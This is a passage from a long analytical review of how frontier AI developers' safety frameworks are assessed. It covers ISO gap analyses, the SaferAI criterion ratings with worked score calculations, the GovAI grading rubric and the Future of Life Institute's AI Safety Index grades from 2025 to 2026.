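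The standards also offer little help with making outside testing work. Ziosi and colleagues cite research showing that testers who see only a model's outputs miss risks, while deeper access could expose the developer's secrets or make the model easier to steal. Studies of early AI audits found that the company under review often chose and paid the assessor and set the scope, and could sometimes block publication of bad results. Developers are ahead of the standards in using outside testing, but how to make the results trustworthy is still unsettled.

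On *incident reporting*, Microsoft uses its channels for reporting policy breaches to report serious incidents as well, and Anthropic's 2025 policy refers to incident-reporting procedures in one of its security standards. Ziosi and colleagues found that ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and Guide 51 do not explicitly address incident reporting. That result depends partly on their choice of standards, because ISO/IEC 42001, which they set aside, includes a control on communicating incidents to users. The gap is therefore narrower than a reader of the memo might think.

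Developers can revise their frameworks much faster than standards bodies revise standards. ISO reviews its standards every five years, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes many standards jointly with ISO, reviews its own every three to twelve years. A developer can therefore add a new kind of safeguard within months, but can also withdraw commitments more easily.

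The memo examined the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which committed the company to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, calls the later rewrite the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic now argues that some of its old commitments make sense only if other companies match them. Parts of the memo's account of Anthropic are therefore out of date, though the ISO 31000 clauses it uses for comparison have not changed since 2018.

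### Where the standards do not fit

A 2026 review by Ziosi and colleagues tests the assumption behind conventional gap analyses that the standard is right and the organisation should catch up. They surveyed the literature on each stage of risk management and listed the unsolved problems for frontier AI. They sorted these into three types: those where AI practice and established risk management do not fit together, those where people agree on what to do but do it poorly, and those where experts have reached no scientific or technical consensus.

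| Stage | Poor fit with established risk management | Poor implementation | No consensus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Identification | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Analysis | 4 | 2 | 5 | 11 |
| Evaluation | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Mitigation | 5 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| All stages | 18 | 12 | 8 | 39 |

(One problem under identification has no type, so the rows and columns do not quite add up.)

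A conventional gap analysis looks for known practices that organisations have failed to apply properly, and only the twelve problems of poor implementation match that description. In the eighteen cases of poor fit, following the standard more closely might not make a developer any safer. These numbers are a rough guide, because they depend on how Ziosi and colleagues divided up the subject. They caution that a stage may have few listed problems because researchers understand it too poorly to identify them. They also left out security safeguards and governance.

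The hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which began in the chemical industry, is one example of poor fit. Engineers take each part of a plant and apply guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to what it is meant to do. For a cooling pipe, they would ask what happens with no flow, too much or too little. A language model has no comparable list of parts, and the harm may come from a user who gets exactly the output they asked for. Researchers have begun adapting these techniques, but Ziosi and colleagues consider them poorly suited to complex interactions and unknown risks.

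Guide 51's order of priority for safeguards is also hard to apply to AI. It puts inherently safe design first because guards can fail and users can ignore warnings. The nearest equivalent for AI is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Early evidence suggests that this can work for complex knowledge, such as parts of science and engineering, but works less well for simpler tendencies, such as producing toxic language. Developers therefore can't assume that earlier safeguards are more reliable, and have to check each one against the risk it is meant to reduce.

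Standards also call for an organisation to know how well its safeguards work. Under ISO/IEC 23894, organisations should consider how effective their controls are and how they might fail. Older industries can learn this from years of operation, but many AI safeguards are too new to have a track record. Ziosi and colleagues classify this problem as a lack of consensus. A developer can comply by writing down its best estimate, and an assessor who reads only the document has no good way to tell whether that estimate is sound or too optimistic.

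Established methods let an organisation combine separate risks into an overall judgement, and one principle allows a risk to rise if others fall by at least as much, but developers' frameworks mostly deal with one risk at a time. Letting a developer offset a higher risk of a pandemic with better protection against fraud would be strange, but without some rule for combining risks, a model could be just under every threshold and still pass. Ziosi and colleagues found little research on whether the traditional methods apply to AI, and they leave open whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

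IEC 31010 includes cost-benefit analysis but notes that it works poorly when uncertainty is great or harms are hard to price. Some frontier developers nevertheless weigh benefits against risks when deciding whether to release a model. They could cite the standard to support using the technique, but it also gives good reasons to distrust the result.

### Comparisons with official guidance

Researchers compared company policies with UK government guidance before anyone compared the frameworks with ISO standards in this detail. The guidance, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, appeared on 27 October 2023, just before the first international AI safety summit, and listed 42 practices in nine categories. Six companies published their own safety policies on the same day at the government's request. The government intended the list as a guide for readers of such policies and left companies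 to judge which practices applied to them, so a missing practice did not mean a company had broken a rule.

Within days, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues had compared the two sets of documents. Their team of 15 researchers gave each company two points for clearly meeting a practice, one for possibly meeting it and none for failing. At least two people checked every score. Anthropic scored highest with 82%, followed by Google DeepMind and Microsoft with 75% each, OpenAI with 74%, Amazon with 58% and Meta with 48%. No company met the practice of inviting outsiders to examine its training data or the practice of preparing for worst-case misuse, for instance by being able to withdraw a model quickly.

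The researchers concluded that no company met more than 82% of best practices. The scoring does not quite support that, because a "maybe" earns half marks. Anthropic's 82% corresponds to about 69 of the 84 available points. A company could earn 69 points by clearly meeting 34 practices and possibly meeting one more, or by clearly meeting only 27 (64% of the list) and possibly meeting the other 15.

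The explanations behind the scores are often more useful than the totals. Anthropic lost points on data controls because it seems to have thought the government meant only users' data, when the guidance also covered training data. A company can quickly correct a misunderstanding like this, but its low score looks the same as that of a company with no controls. Every company met the practice of conducting research to advance AI safety, but Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues suspected that the government had worded it too vaguely.

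In March 2024, *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, made a narrower comparison that covered only Anthropic's policy and gave no scores. It started from 27 detailed British recommendations on policies of this kind. Four researchers each picked the six they considered essential, and the group kept those that at least half had chosen. They then merged two recommendations on risk thresholds, which left seven.

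They praised Anthropic for promising to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate and for forecasting future capabilities as well as testing current ones. They also found that Anthropic planned to consult governments only in a narrow emergency and put off outside verification until its models reached a higher danger level than the researchers thought wise.

Their most detailed criticism shows how a relative definition of risk can hide a large number. Anthropic had tentatively set one of its highest thresholds at the point where AI misuse in some field, such as biology, became as great a risk as misuse without AI. Anderson-Samways and colleagues cited research that put the existing risk of a biological catastrophe at about 1 in 100 a year. For events that kill at least 1,000 people, the highest tolerances they found in other industries ranged from 1 in 10,000 a year down to 1 in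 10 billion. Anthropic's threshold was therefore about a hundred times the top of that range:

(1 ÷ 100) ÷ (1 ÷ 10,000) = 100

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Anthropic. Industry tolerances usually limit the risk that remains with safeguards in place, while Anthropic's threshold marked the point at which stronger safeguards were required, so crossing it did not mean Anthropic would accept that much risk. The criticism of the moving baseline still holds, because estimates of the existing risk vary and a developer could choose whichever estimate suited it.

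The EU's Code of Practice has since become a more demanding official benchmark. In 2025 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the Code's Safety and Security chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. The Code also includes several practices where developers had gone beyond the general ISO standards. According to the 2026 review, it requires developers to obtain independent outside assessment under certain conditions, monitor models after release and report serious incidents. A framework can therefore exceed ISO 31000 on these points and still not meet the Code's requirements.

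METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) works through the Code in detail by presenting a complete framework for an imaginary developer, rather than assessing an existing one. It marks each passage as drawn from the Code or the AI Act, from California's SB 53, or from none of these. The last group includes example methods and other good practices that the legal texts don't spell out. In one passage, the developer runs lighter tests each time the effective computing power behind a model doubles, and repeats its full assessment of its most capable released models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

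A developer can compare its own framework with METR's example to find missing passages. The example helps less with judgement, because a developer could copy every passage and have a well-organised framework whose thresholds nobody had justified. After the list of events that trigger a test, for instance, METR leaves a bracketed note telling the developer to add its reasons for choosing those events. METR also warns that the draft may not fully comply with the law and that it doesn't consider the document good enough to reduce risk to acceptable levels.

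The December 2025 edition of METR's comparison of twelve developers' frameworks mentions relevant guidance from the Code and SB 53. It shows where the frameworks and the Code cover the same subject, but not whether a developer meets a measure.

### What a comparison in words can establish

A blank entry in a gap analysis can have several causes, which a written explanation can distinguish. The developer may use another name for a practice, as when it calls risk treatment "mitigation". It may use the standard's term with a different meaning, as with "evaluation". It may have the practice but not publish it. Ziosi and colleagues raise this possibility about how developers weigh uncertainty and make decisions on risk. Or the standard may require something that makes little sense for a general-purpose model. Each cause needs a different remedy, and only some require the developer to change how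 it works.

Words are much worse at conveying size. The memo uses words such as "most", "some" and "rarely", which are hard to interpret when there are only five frameworks. For example, one, two or three of the developers named in its discussion of Guide 51 make the separation set out in that guide, depending on whether Meta's check of remaining risk and OpenAI's plan for judging its safeguards count as a second judgement. A scorer would have had to decide each case and record the answer, which another reader could then have disputed.

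The memo also doesn't support a ranking of developers. Anthropic appears as an example more often than Google DeepMind, but a developer can appear often because it does something well, does it unusually, or wrote more down. The memo doesn't weigh the gaps against each other either. A missing definition of risk and a missing estimate of severity each get a few sentences, although the missing estimate could matter far more to a release decision. Without that weighting, someone who repeated the exercise on the 2026 frameworks could describe what had changed but would struggle to say whether a developer had moved closer to ISO 31000 overall.

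## Scoring frameworks criterion by criterion: the SaferAI ratings

The comparisons with ISO standards describe gaps but don't measure how large they are. SaferAI, whose researchers designed the yardstick drawn from aviation, nuclear power and finance, has quantified the gaps since 2024. In the latest version of its ratings, by Stelling and colleagues, twelve safety frameworks score between 8% and 34%.

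Each total combines 65 judgements about what a document says. A reader who knows how the researchers made and combined them can tell which differences between developers' totals are meaningful.

### From maturity levels to percentages

SaferAI published its first ratings in October 2024. It rated companies on a maturity scale from 0 to 5 and considered everything they had made public, including research papers and system cards (reports on individual models).

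SaferAI changed both the scale and the evidence for the second edition, in July 2025. According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), it reviewed only the companies' safety frameworks and scored them from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria. Anthropic came first with 35%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, Meta with 22%, Google DeepMind with 20% and xAI with 18%. SaferAI rated none of them better than "weak".

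Anthropic and Google DeepMind both did worse than in 2024, and OpenAI took second place from Google DeepMind. This doesn't show that either company's risk management had deteriorated, because published research could earn credit in the first edition but not in the second, so a company could do worse without changing its practices. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, said that Google scored comparatively low despite some good safety research because its policies contain few solid commitments.

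Stelling and colleagues give three reasons for narrowing the evidence to frameworks:

- A framework is a formal commitment to continuing practice, whereas a paper or system card may record something a company did once. Anthropic, for example, described open-ended red teaming in a 2022 paper, but an outsider can't tell whether it still does this.
- Some companies publish far more than others, which could favour the larger ones.
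- System cards vary in depth, even between models from the same company.

The choice makes the comparison between companies fairer, but developers get no credit for good practices they describe only in a system card.

Stelling and colleagues' December 2025 paper, revised in 2026, keeps the percentage scale and the 65 criteria. They intend to keep the method fixed so that readers can track a developer across framework versions. The percentage editions are much easier to compare with each other than with the 2024 ratings, but small changes still mean little. For example, Anthropic went from 35% to 34%, although the later score is for a policy from May 2025, before the July edition came out.

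### How the scoring works

Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from Campos and colleagues' scheme and grouped them into four dimensions: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. Each criterion has a short checklist. To do well on defining a risk tolerance in words, for instance, a framework must give each area of risk a clear tolerance, such as an amount of economic damage from cyberattacks or a number of deaths from biological weapons.

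With 65 criteria and twelve developers, the researchers had 780 scores to assign. They used seven levels:

| Score | What it means |
|---|---|
| 0% | The framework does not mention the subject |
| 10% | It barely acknowledges the subject and gives almost no detail |
| 25% | It addresses part of the subject, with sparse detail |
| 50% | It describes a structured approach but leaves important gaps |
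| 75% | It gives substantial detail, with minor gaps |
| 90% | It is comprehensive and deals with unusual cases |
| 100% | It meets the highest possible standard in every respect |

The levels are closer together at the ends because the researchers thought that distinguishing no mention from a slight one required more precision than separating the middling cases. The gaps in the middle are wider, so a single disagreement there has a large effect. Stelling and colleagues concede that the line between 25% and 50% is not always sharp, yet a developer given 25% rather than 50% gets half the marks for that criterion.

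The original definitions of the levels also refer to "implementation", which is "exemplary" at 100%. Semafor explained the scale in similar terms. But the researchers read only the frameworks, so even a perfect score just means that the developer has described a practice extremely well.

A developer that uses *discretionary wording*, such as saying it "may consider" a step, scores lower than one that says it "will" take the step. Google DeepMind lost marks for changing a statement that it "will" update its safety case (its structured argument that a model is safe enough) to say that it "may" do so if it considers this necessary. The rule gives developers the opposite incentive to California's penalties, which make a firm promise riskier than a vague one.

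Stelling and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that a framework should let outsiders examine a company's plans before a danger arises, which outsiders can't do if the company hasn't committed to a specific course of action. They accept that independent auditors could provide some of the same accountability by checking what a company actually does, and companies earn credit for such audits under some criteria.

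A few criteria can be scored in two ways. For safeguards against misuse and security measures against model theft, a developer can specify its measures precisely and show that they are sufficient, or it can have outsiders verify that they are, and the higher score counts. None of the twelve developers scored higher on outside verification than on its own description and evidence in either area, so the second option did not change any scores.

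#### How the weights work

Each dimension makes up a quarter of the total score, although the number of criteria ranges from nine in risk identification to 21 in risk treatment. On average, a criterion in risk identification counts more than twice as much as one in risk treatment. Within each dimension, the researchers weighted criteria by how important they thought each practice was. Covering the main known risks is worth 5% of the total, while a promise to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference is worth about 0.2%.

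Only five criteria specifically require numerical tolerances or thresholds, and together they make up about 9% of the total weight. A developer that expressed all of these in words could in principle still score around 91%. This helps answer the common objection that nobody can yet produce the numbers the ratings require, since that difficulty can't explain why the best framework scores 34%.

#### Who did the scoring

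One researcher first scored risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, and risk treatment, while another scored governance. Two more then reviewed every score, checking that the reasoning was sound and that similar passages from different developers received similar marks. The team discussed disagreements until few remained. Because the reviewers saw the existing scores instead of scoring independently, the process doesn't show how often separate scorers would agree.

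The researchers also published their reasoning for each score, usually with quotations from the framework and advice on how to improve it. This commentary runs to more than 100,000 words, for about 100 pages of frameworks. Low scores are the easiest to dispute, because a developer that received 0% only has to point to a relevant passage the scorers missed, whereas one that received 50% has to argue about how much detail is enough.

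### From a sentence to a score

The *evaluation frequency* criterion is an example of how SaferAI turns a framework's text into a score. Under its checklist, a developer should commit to repeating its tests regularly, set the schedule by both time and how far its models have scaled up, and explain why it chose that schedule.

Anthropic scored 100%. Its May 2025 policy required a comprehensive assessment when a model's "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for efficiency gains) had grown fourfold, and also after six months of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods. Naver scored 90% for promising tests every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold.

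Microsoft followed with 75%. It commits to re-evaluating its models at least every six months to account for improvements made after training. Magic promised quarterly tests but scored 50%, the same as G42. It is unclear from the checklist alone why a six-month schedule should score higher than a quarterly one.

Of the other seven developers, Google DeepMind scored highest, at 10%. It once set a fixed schedule but now promises only "regular" evaluations. OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA and Cohere scored 0%.

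The SaferAI ratings show differences between frameworks that a simple count of topics misses. In its count, METR credited nine of the twelve developers with covering the timing of tests, but only five scored above 10% for it in the SaferAI ratings, because a framework can mention timing without committing to repeat the tests on any schedule.

Anthropic's perfect score looks generous. In the passages the scorers quote, Anthropic explains that it measures accumulated improvements in calendar time because it has no better metric yet. It doesn't explain there why it chose six months or a fourfold increase, although clear reasoning is on the checklist. The passages also show that Anthropic previously used a three-month interval, as Naver does now. Under this criterion, scorers give credit for a clear schedule but no extra credit for a shorter one.

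Evaluation frequency is one of five criteria on how a developer monitors its models' capabilities. The researchers combine them in a weighted average:

| Criterion | Weight | Anthropic | Best score | Developer with the best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests try as hard as a real attacker would to bring out dangerous capabilities | 30% | 75% | 90% | OpenAI |
| Tests follow a regular schedule | 25% | 100% | 100% | Anthropic |
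| Assessments allow for improvements made after training | 15% | 50% | 50% | Anthropic and Microsoft |
| Outsiders review the test methods | 15% | 10% | 25% | G42 and Magic |
| Outsiders repeat the tests | 15% | 50% | 50% | Anthropic |
| **Weighted average** | | **64%** | **71%** | |

For Anthropic, the calculation is:

(0.30 × 75) + (0.25 × 100) + (0.15 × 50) + (0.15 × 10) + (0.15 × 50) = 64%

Anthropic's score of 50% for having outsiders repeat its tests is also debatable. The company earned it by promising to publish key evaluation materials and consult experts, but it didn't commit to having anyone reproduce its results.

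The 64% makes up two-fifths of a score for monitoring, which makes up half of risk treatment, which is a quarter of the total. By the time it reaches the total, evaluation frequency has a weight of 1.25%:

0.25 × 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.25 = 0.0125

Anthropic's clear schedule therefore adds 1.25 percentage points to its total, which is slightly more than its whole lead over OpenAI.

### The results

The third version of the paper gives these scores:

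| Developer | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 24% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 22% | 18% |
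| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 17% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| **Median** | **16%** | **17%** | **21%** | **20%** | **18%** |

Because the four dimensions count equally, anyone can check a total by averaging them. For Anthropic:

(26 + 21 + 41 + 49) ÷ 4 = 34.25, or 34%

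OpenAI's unrounded average is 33.25%, close enough to Anthropic's that changing a few judgements could reverse their order. The gap between these two and most of the others is harder to attribute to a few judgements. The median developer scores 18%, about half of Anthropic's score, and only four of the twelve score above 20%.

No developer reaches 50% in any dimension. Stelling and colleagues call their criteria aspirational and say that low scores may be natural in a field much younger than aviation or nuclear power. The choice of criteria clearly affects the scores. When Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues scored companies against the UK government's guidance in 2023, Anthropic got 82%. Its policy has changed since then, but so have the list of practices and the scoring rules, so we can't tell from the two scores whether Anthropic has become less careful.

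The totals also hide large differences between frameworks. xAI scores 22% for identifying risks and 5% for treating them, while Microsoft scores 7% and 28%. Averaging lets a strength in one area make up for a weakness in another, which makes little sense if the areas depend on each other. A company that identifies a danger but has no plan for dealing with it hasn't reduced the risk. The dimension scores are therefore a better starting point than the totals for finding where a framework falls short.

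G42, an AI company based in the United Arab Emirates, ranks third mainly because of its governance score. Without governance, it would average about 20%, behind Meta and Google DeepMind at about 23%. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, as the paper discloses. A framework written with SaferAI's advice could be expected to match SaferAI's criteria even without favouritism in the scoring, so G42's rank is weaker evidence than those of the other developers.

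The ranking of the big developers also depends on what the researchers chose to measure. Meta scores one point above Google DeepMind here but falls behind it in some broader safety ratings, which also consider research and system cards. Stelling and colleagues attribute Meta's result to more explicit commitments on risk modelling and monitoring after release, and Google DeepMind's to more frequent use of discretionary wording.

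### The peer ceiling

A framework that scores 34% may be far from what is expected in aviation but close to the best any AI developer has managed. To measure the second comparison separately, Stelling and colleagues calculate a peer ceiling. This is the score a hypothetical developer would get, under the usual weights, if it matched the highest score any of the twelve received on each criterion.

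In the monitoring example, the imaginary developer tests as thoroughly as OpenAI promises to, follows a schedule as clear as Anthropic's and has its methods reviewed as much as G42 or Magic does. It scores 71%, compared with 64% for Anthropic, the highest-scoring real developer in that group.

| Dimension | Median | Best developer | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
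| Analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 28% |
| Treatment | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| **Total** | **18%** | **34% (Anthropic)** | **51%** |

The ceiling for analysis and evaluation can't be right. It equals OpenAI's own score, but it should be higher because several developers beat OpenAI on individual criteria in that dimension. For instance, G42 scored 90% on describing how secure a model must be at each level of capability, while OpenAI scored 10%. Combining the best scores in the paper's appendix gives a ceiling of about 39% for this dimension, which raises the overall ceiling to about 54%, the figure in the paper's abstract.

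With either figure, a developer could score roughly three times the median by copying commitments its competitors have already published. This is the most useful result in the ratings for anyone who thinks the aviation comparison is unfair, because it compares AI developers with each other.

Different dimensions may also call for different remedies, because the gap between the median and the ceiling varies. It is largest in governance, at 55 percentage points. Stelling and colleagues suggest that good governance practices exist, partly because companies can borrow them from banking and other industries, but that most AI developers have yet to adopt them. In analysis and evaluation, they report a gap of 11 points and suggest that the methods may not exist. The corrected ceiling doubles that gap to about 22 points, which is still the smallest of the four but leaves more room for copying existing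 practices than they thought.

On 24 of the 65 criteria, the highest score belongs to one of the seven companies outside what Stelling and colleagues call the "frontier five" (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). The leading developers may have something to learn from these companies. But Stelling and colleagues also suggest that companies with less capable models find it easier to make ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

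The peer ceiling therefore shows what developers have been willing to write down. It doesn't show that one company could keep all of these commitments at once, or that a practice that suits a cloud provider would suit a small laboratory. It is probably also a little too high, because the highest of twelve imprecise scores on each criterion tends to be one where the researchers were generous. The ceiling can also fall when a company drops a practice that everyone still knows how to carry out. If Anthropic dropped its testing schedule, for example, the ceiling on that criterion would fall to Naver's 90%.

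### Which frameworks the scores describe

Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic on version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. They left out the Frontier Compliance Framework that Anthropic published in December 2025 because they considered the older policy more comprehensive. Commitments that appear only in the newer document therefore received no credit.

Google DeepMind and xAI replaced their frameworks during the study, so the researchers rescored the affected criteria and checked the other developers' scores for consistency. The published results therefore apply to version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework and to xAI's August 2025 text. METR's December 2025 comparison lists the same versions for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and version 2 for OpenAI.

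Some of these documents are out of date. Anthropic, for example, replaced its policy in February 2026, after the assessment had closed. SaferAI does not appear to have published newer ratings, so Anthropic's 34% score applies to the old policy.

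## Grades from expert panels and general safety scorecards

SaferAI's scorers judge the text of a framework, not whether the developer is able or likely to keep its promises. In other assessments, experts consider these questions too and give each developer a letter grade. The experts can draw on evidence that no framework contains, but it is harder for outsiders to work out why a developer received a particular grade.

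### A rubric for grading frameworks

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed a way for governments, researchers and civil society to grade frameworks when only four companies had published one. The GovAI researchers thought companies shouldn't grade their own frameworks. They also expected that regulators might one day have to judge frameworks and would need practice.

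The rubric has seven criteria in three categories, with 21 indicators that make the criteria more concrete. Effectiveness covers whether the framework would keep risk at an acceptable level if the company followed it. Adherence covers whether the company will follow it, and assurance covers whether outsiders can confirm both.

| Category | Criterion | What graders look for |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Credibility | A clear account of how the measures keep risk down, with evidence and expert agreement behind it |
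| Effectiveness | Robustness | Safety margins, overlapping safeguards, stress tests and regular revision |
| Adherence | Feasibility | Commitments the company can meet with the skills and resources it has |
| Adherence | Compliance | Clear owners, incentives to comply, monitoring and oversight |
| Adherence | Empowerment | Staff with enough resources and freedom from interference |
| Assurance | Transparency | Clear, complete commitments, with reasons for them |
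| Assurance | External scrutiny | Expert review of the framework and audits of how the company carries it out |

Credibility is the furthest of these from a gap analysis. Graders judging it ask whether the framework would work. Alaga and colleagues point out that the answer may have little to do with current best practice. The ideal framework might, for example, rule out training any frontier model until the company can formally verify that the model is safe. A developer could follow every step of ISO 31000 and still get a low grade if nobody had shown that its safeguards stop attackers.

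The rubric also grades feasibility, which SaferAI doesn't. A small developer that promised thorough tests every month could earn high marks from SaferAI for making a firm, specific commitment. Graders using the rubric would also ask whether the developer had the staff and money to run the tests, and whether the tests existed yet. A company could score well on feasibility by promising very little, so graders have to mark down weak promises under credibility.

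Each criterion gets a letter grade from A, the gold standard, to F. The grade combines how fully the framework meets the criterion, how much room it leaves for improvement and whether the company's effort matches the stakes. The rubric doesn't specify which grade to give when these conflict, as they would if a start-up worked hard on its framework but left large gaps in it.

Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways to collect the grades:

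- In a *survey*, independent experts, ideally more than 20, grade each criterion. The organisers report the average and can add the spread of grades and the reasons for them.
- A *Delphi study* starts with the same survey. The experts then read anonymous summaries of each other's reasoning, discuss them in a workshop and may change their grades. This takes longer, and participants may follow the most prominent expert rather than the best argument.
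- In an *audit*, assessors see confidential documents, interview staff and can watch safety tests. It is the slowest method and depends on the company's cooperation.

The choice of method matters most for adherence. A survey respondent can read who is responsible for a risk, but can't see whether the safety team has enough money or whether the product team can overrule it. An auditor is much more likely to find out.

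The researchers advise against a single overall grade. Suppose a framework earns an F for both credibility and robustness and an A for everything else. If an A is worth four points and an F none, the average is:

(5 × 4 + 2 × 0) ÷ 7 ≈ 2.9

That is roughly a B-, for a framework that probably wouldn't control the risk.

The paper includes a table of grades for five hypothetical frameworks, but it doesn't grade Anthropic, OpenAI or any other real developer. The Future of Life Institute's mid-2026 list of related assessments includes none that use the rubric, and the Institute uses different criteria for its own grades.

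### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has published four editions of its *AI Safety Index* since December 2024. The Summer 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. One domain is safety frameworks, and the others are risk assessment, current harms, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

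The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (Summer 2025) explains how the Institute chose its indicators. An indicator should reveal real differences between companies, be clearly defined and have enough public evidence behind it. The Institute also prefers measures that companies have carried out to ones they have only announced, and looks for indicators that reward exceptional practice.

Because the Institute's grades require public evidence, they leave out some important subjects, such as how much companies invest in protecting model weights, which they rarely disclose. Two indicators give companies credit for answering the Institute's own survey and for endorsing its October 2025 statement on superintelligence. Both belong to the information-sharing domain, so they affect a company's overall grade but not its grade for its framework.

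For the safety-frameworks domain, the Institute uses SaferAI's four dimensions. In Summer 2025 it used SaferAI's assessment, and its own panel decided how much each part counted. Since the Winter 2025 edition, the panel has done all the scoring, using SaferAI's indicators. SaferAI also supplied its underlying evidence for the Summer 2026 edition. According to that edition, SaferAI's latest update was in July 2026, so SaferAI may have newer scores than those in the paper by Stelling and colleagues.

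The Institute's staff compile grading sheets for the panel that set out what each company has said or done on each indicator. The row on risk tolerance, for example, shows that OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI defines a catastrophic event as one causing more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The same row includes California's legal definition of catastrophic risk, which starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

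The sheets also cover research papers, press investigations, test results and answers to a company survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai completed in 2026. They summarize European, American and Chinese rules for context, but the Institute tells graders not to treat these summaries as an official marking scheme. The Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful.

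The Summer 2026 panel had seven experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The Institute says it chose people with relevant expertise and no conflicts of interest. Panelists grade only the domains that match their expertise. They give each company one letter grade per domain and decide for themselves how much each indicator counts.

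*Combining the grades.* The Institute converts the letters into points, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averages the graders' points within each domain and then averages the six domains. In Summer 2025, for example, Anthropic's overall score was:

(2.5 + 2.8 + 2.15 + 1.0 + 3.7 + 3.7) ÷ 6 = 2.64

Anthropic scored 2.15 for its safety framework. Its overall C+ was due mainly to its 3.7 for governance and information sharing. The domain grade is therefore a better guide to a company's framework than the overall grade.

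### Grades for safety frameworks, 2025 to 2026

The Summer 2026 edition gives only letters for each domain, while the two 2025 editions also give scores.

| Developer | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.15) | C+ (2.65) | B- |
| OpenAI | C (2.00) | C+ (2.55) | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.50) | C+ (2.45) | C |
| Meta | D+ (1.50) | D+ (1.62) | C- |
| xAI | D+ (1.50) | D+ (1.50) | D |
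| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | F (0.00) | D- (0.88) | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | F (0.55) | D- |
| DeepSeek | F (0.00) | F (0.55) | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | F |

The largest change was Google DeepMind's gain of almost a full point between the two 2025 editions. It had published a new version of its framework in the meantime. Reviewers quoted in the Winter 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) praised the company for adding harmful manipulation and misalignment to the framework, and for early-warning tests that leave a safety buffer.

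The new text may not explain the whole rise, because companies without a new framework also improved. Anthropic gained 0.5 points and OpenAI 0.55, although both had published their frameworks before the Institute stopped collecting evidence for the Summer 2025 edition. DeepSeek, which had no framework, also gained 0.55 points.

Between those editions, the Institute added two experts to the panel, stopped basing the grading on SaferAI's finished assessment, and added explanations of Chinese regulation and the EU's Code of Practice to the sheets. Any of these changes could have raised the grades, so a half-point difference between editions is weak evidence that a framework has improved.

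Small differences within an edition are no more reliable. In Winter 2025 the Institute required at least three graders per domain, and the panel had eight members. If one grader had raised a company's grades by a full letter, the company's average would have risen by 0.13 to 0.33 points. Only 0.1 points separated Anthropic from OpenAI, and OpenAI from Google DeepMind.

Letter grades can make these differences look bigger or smaller than they are. A B- starts at 2.7, so Anthropic's move from C+ to B- in Summer 2026 may be a gain of as little as 0.05 points. Google DeepMind's fall from C+ to C was a loss of at least 0.15 points. The cut-offs also led to an inconsistency in that edition's overall results, where OpenAI's 2.28 is a C in the table and a C+ in the text.

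Anthropic's B- is the highest grade in this domain in any of the three editions, but some of the panel's harshest comments are also about Anthropic. By then the company had dropped its old pause commitment and made any pause depend partly on what its competitors do. One reviewer thought that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The panel also described Anthropic's framework as the most detailed, and credited it with risk tiers, a named responsible officer and outside reviews of its risk reports. It is unclear from the published results whether the loss of the pause commitment lowered the grade or the graders gave it little weight.

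The Future of Life Institute said that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their pause commitments. Meta's grade still rose after it published a more detailed framework in April 2026, which reviewers praised for its threat modelling. Google DeepMind's grade fell. Reviewers said its earlier pause commitments no longer had any real effect, and criticised the company for lacking audits and a clear decision-maker.

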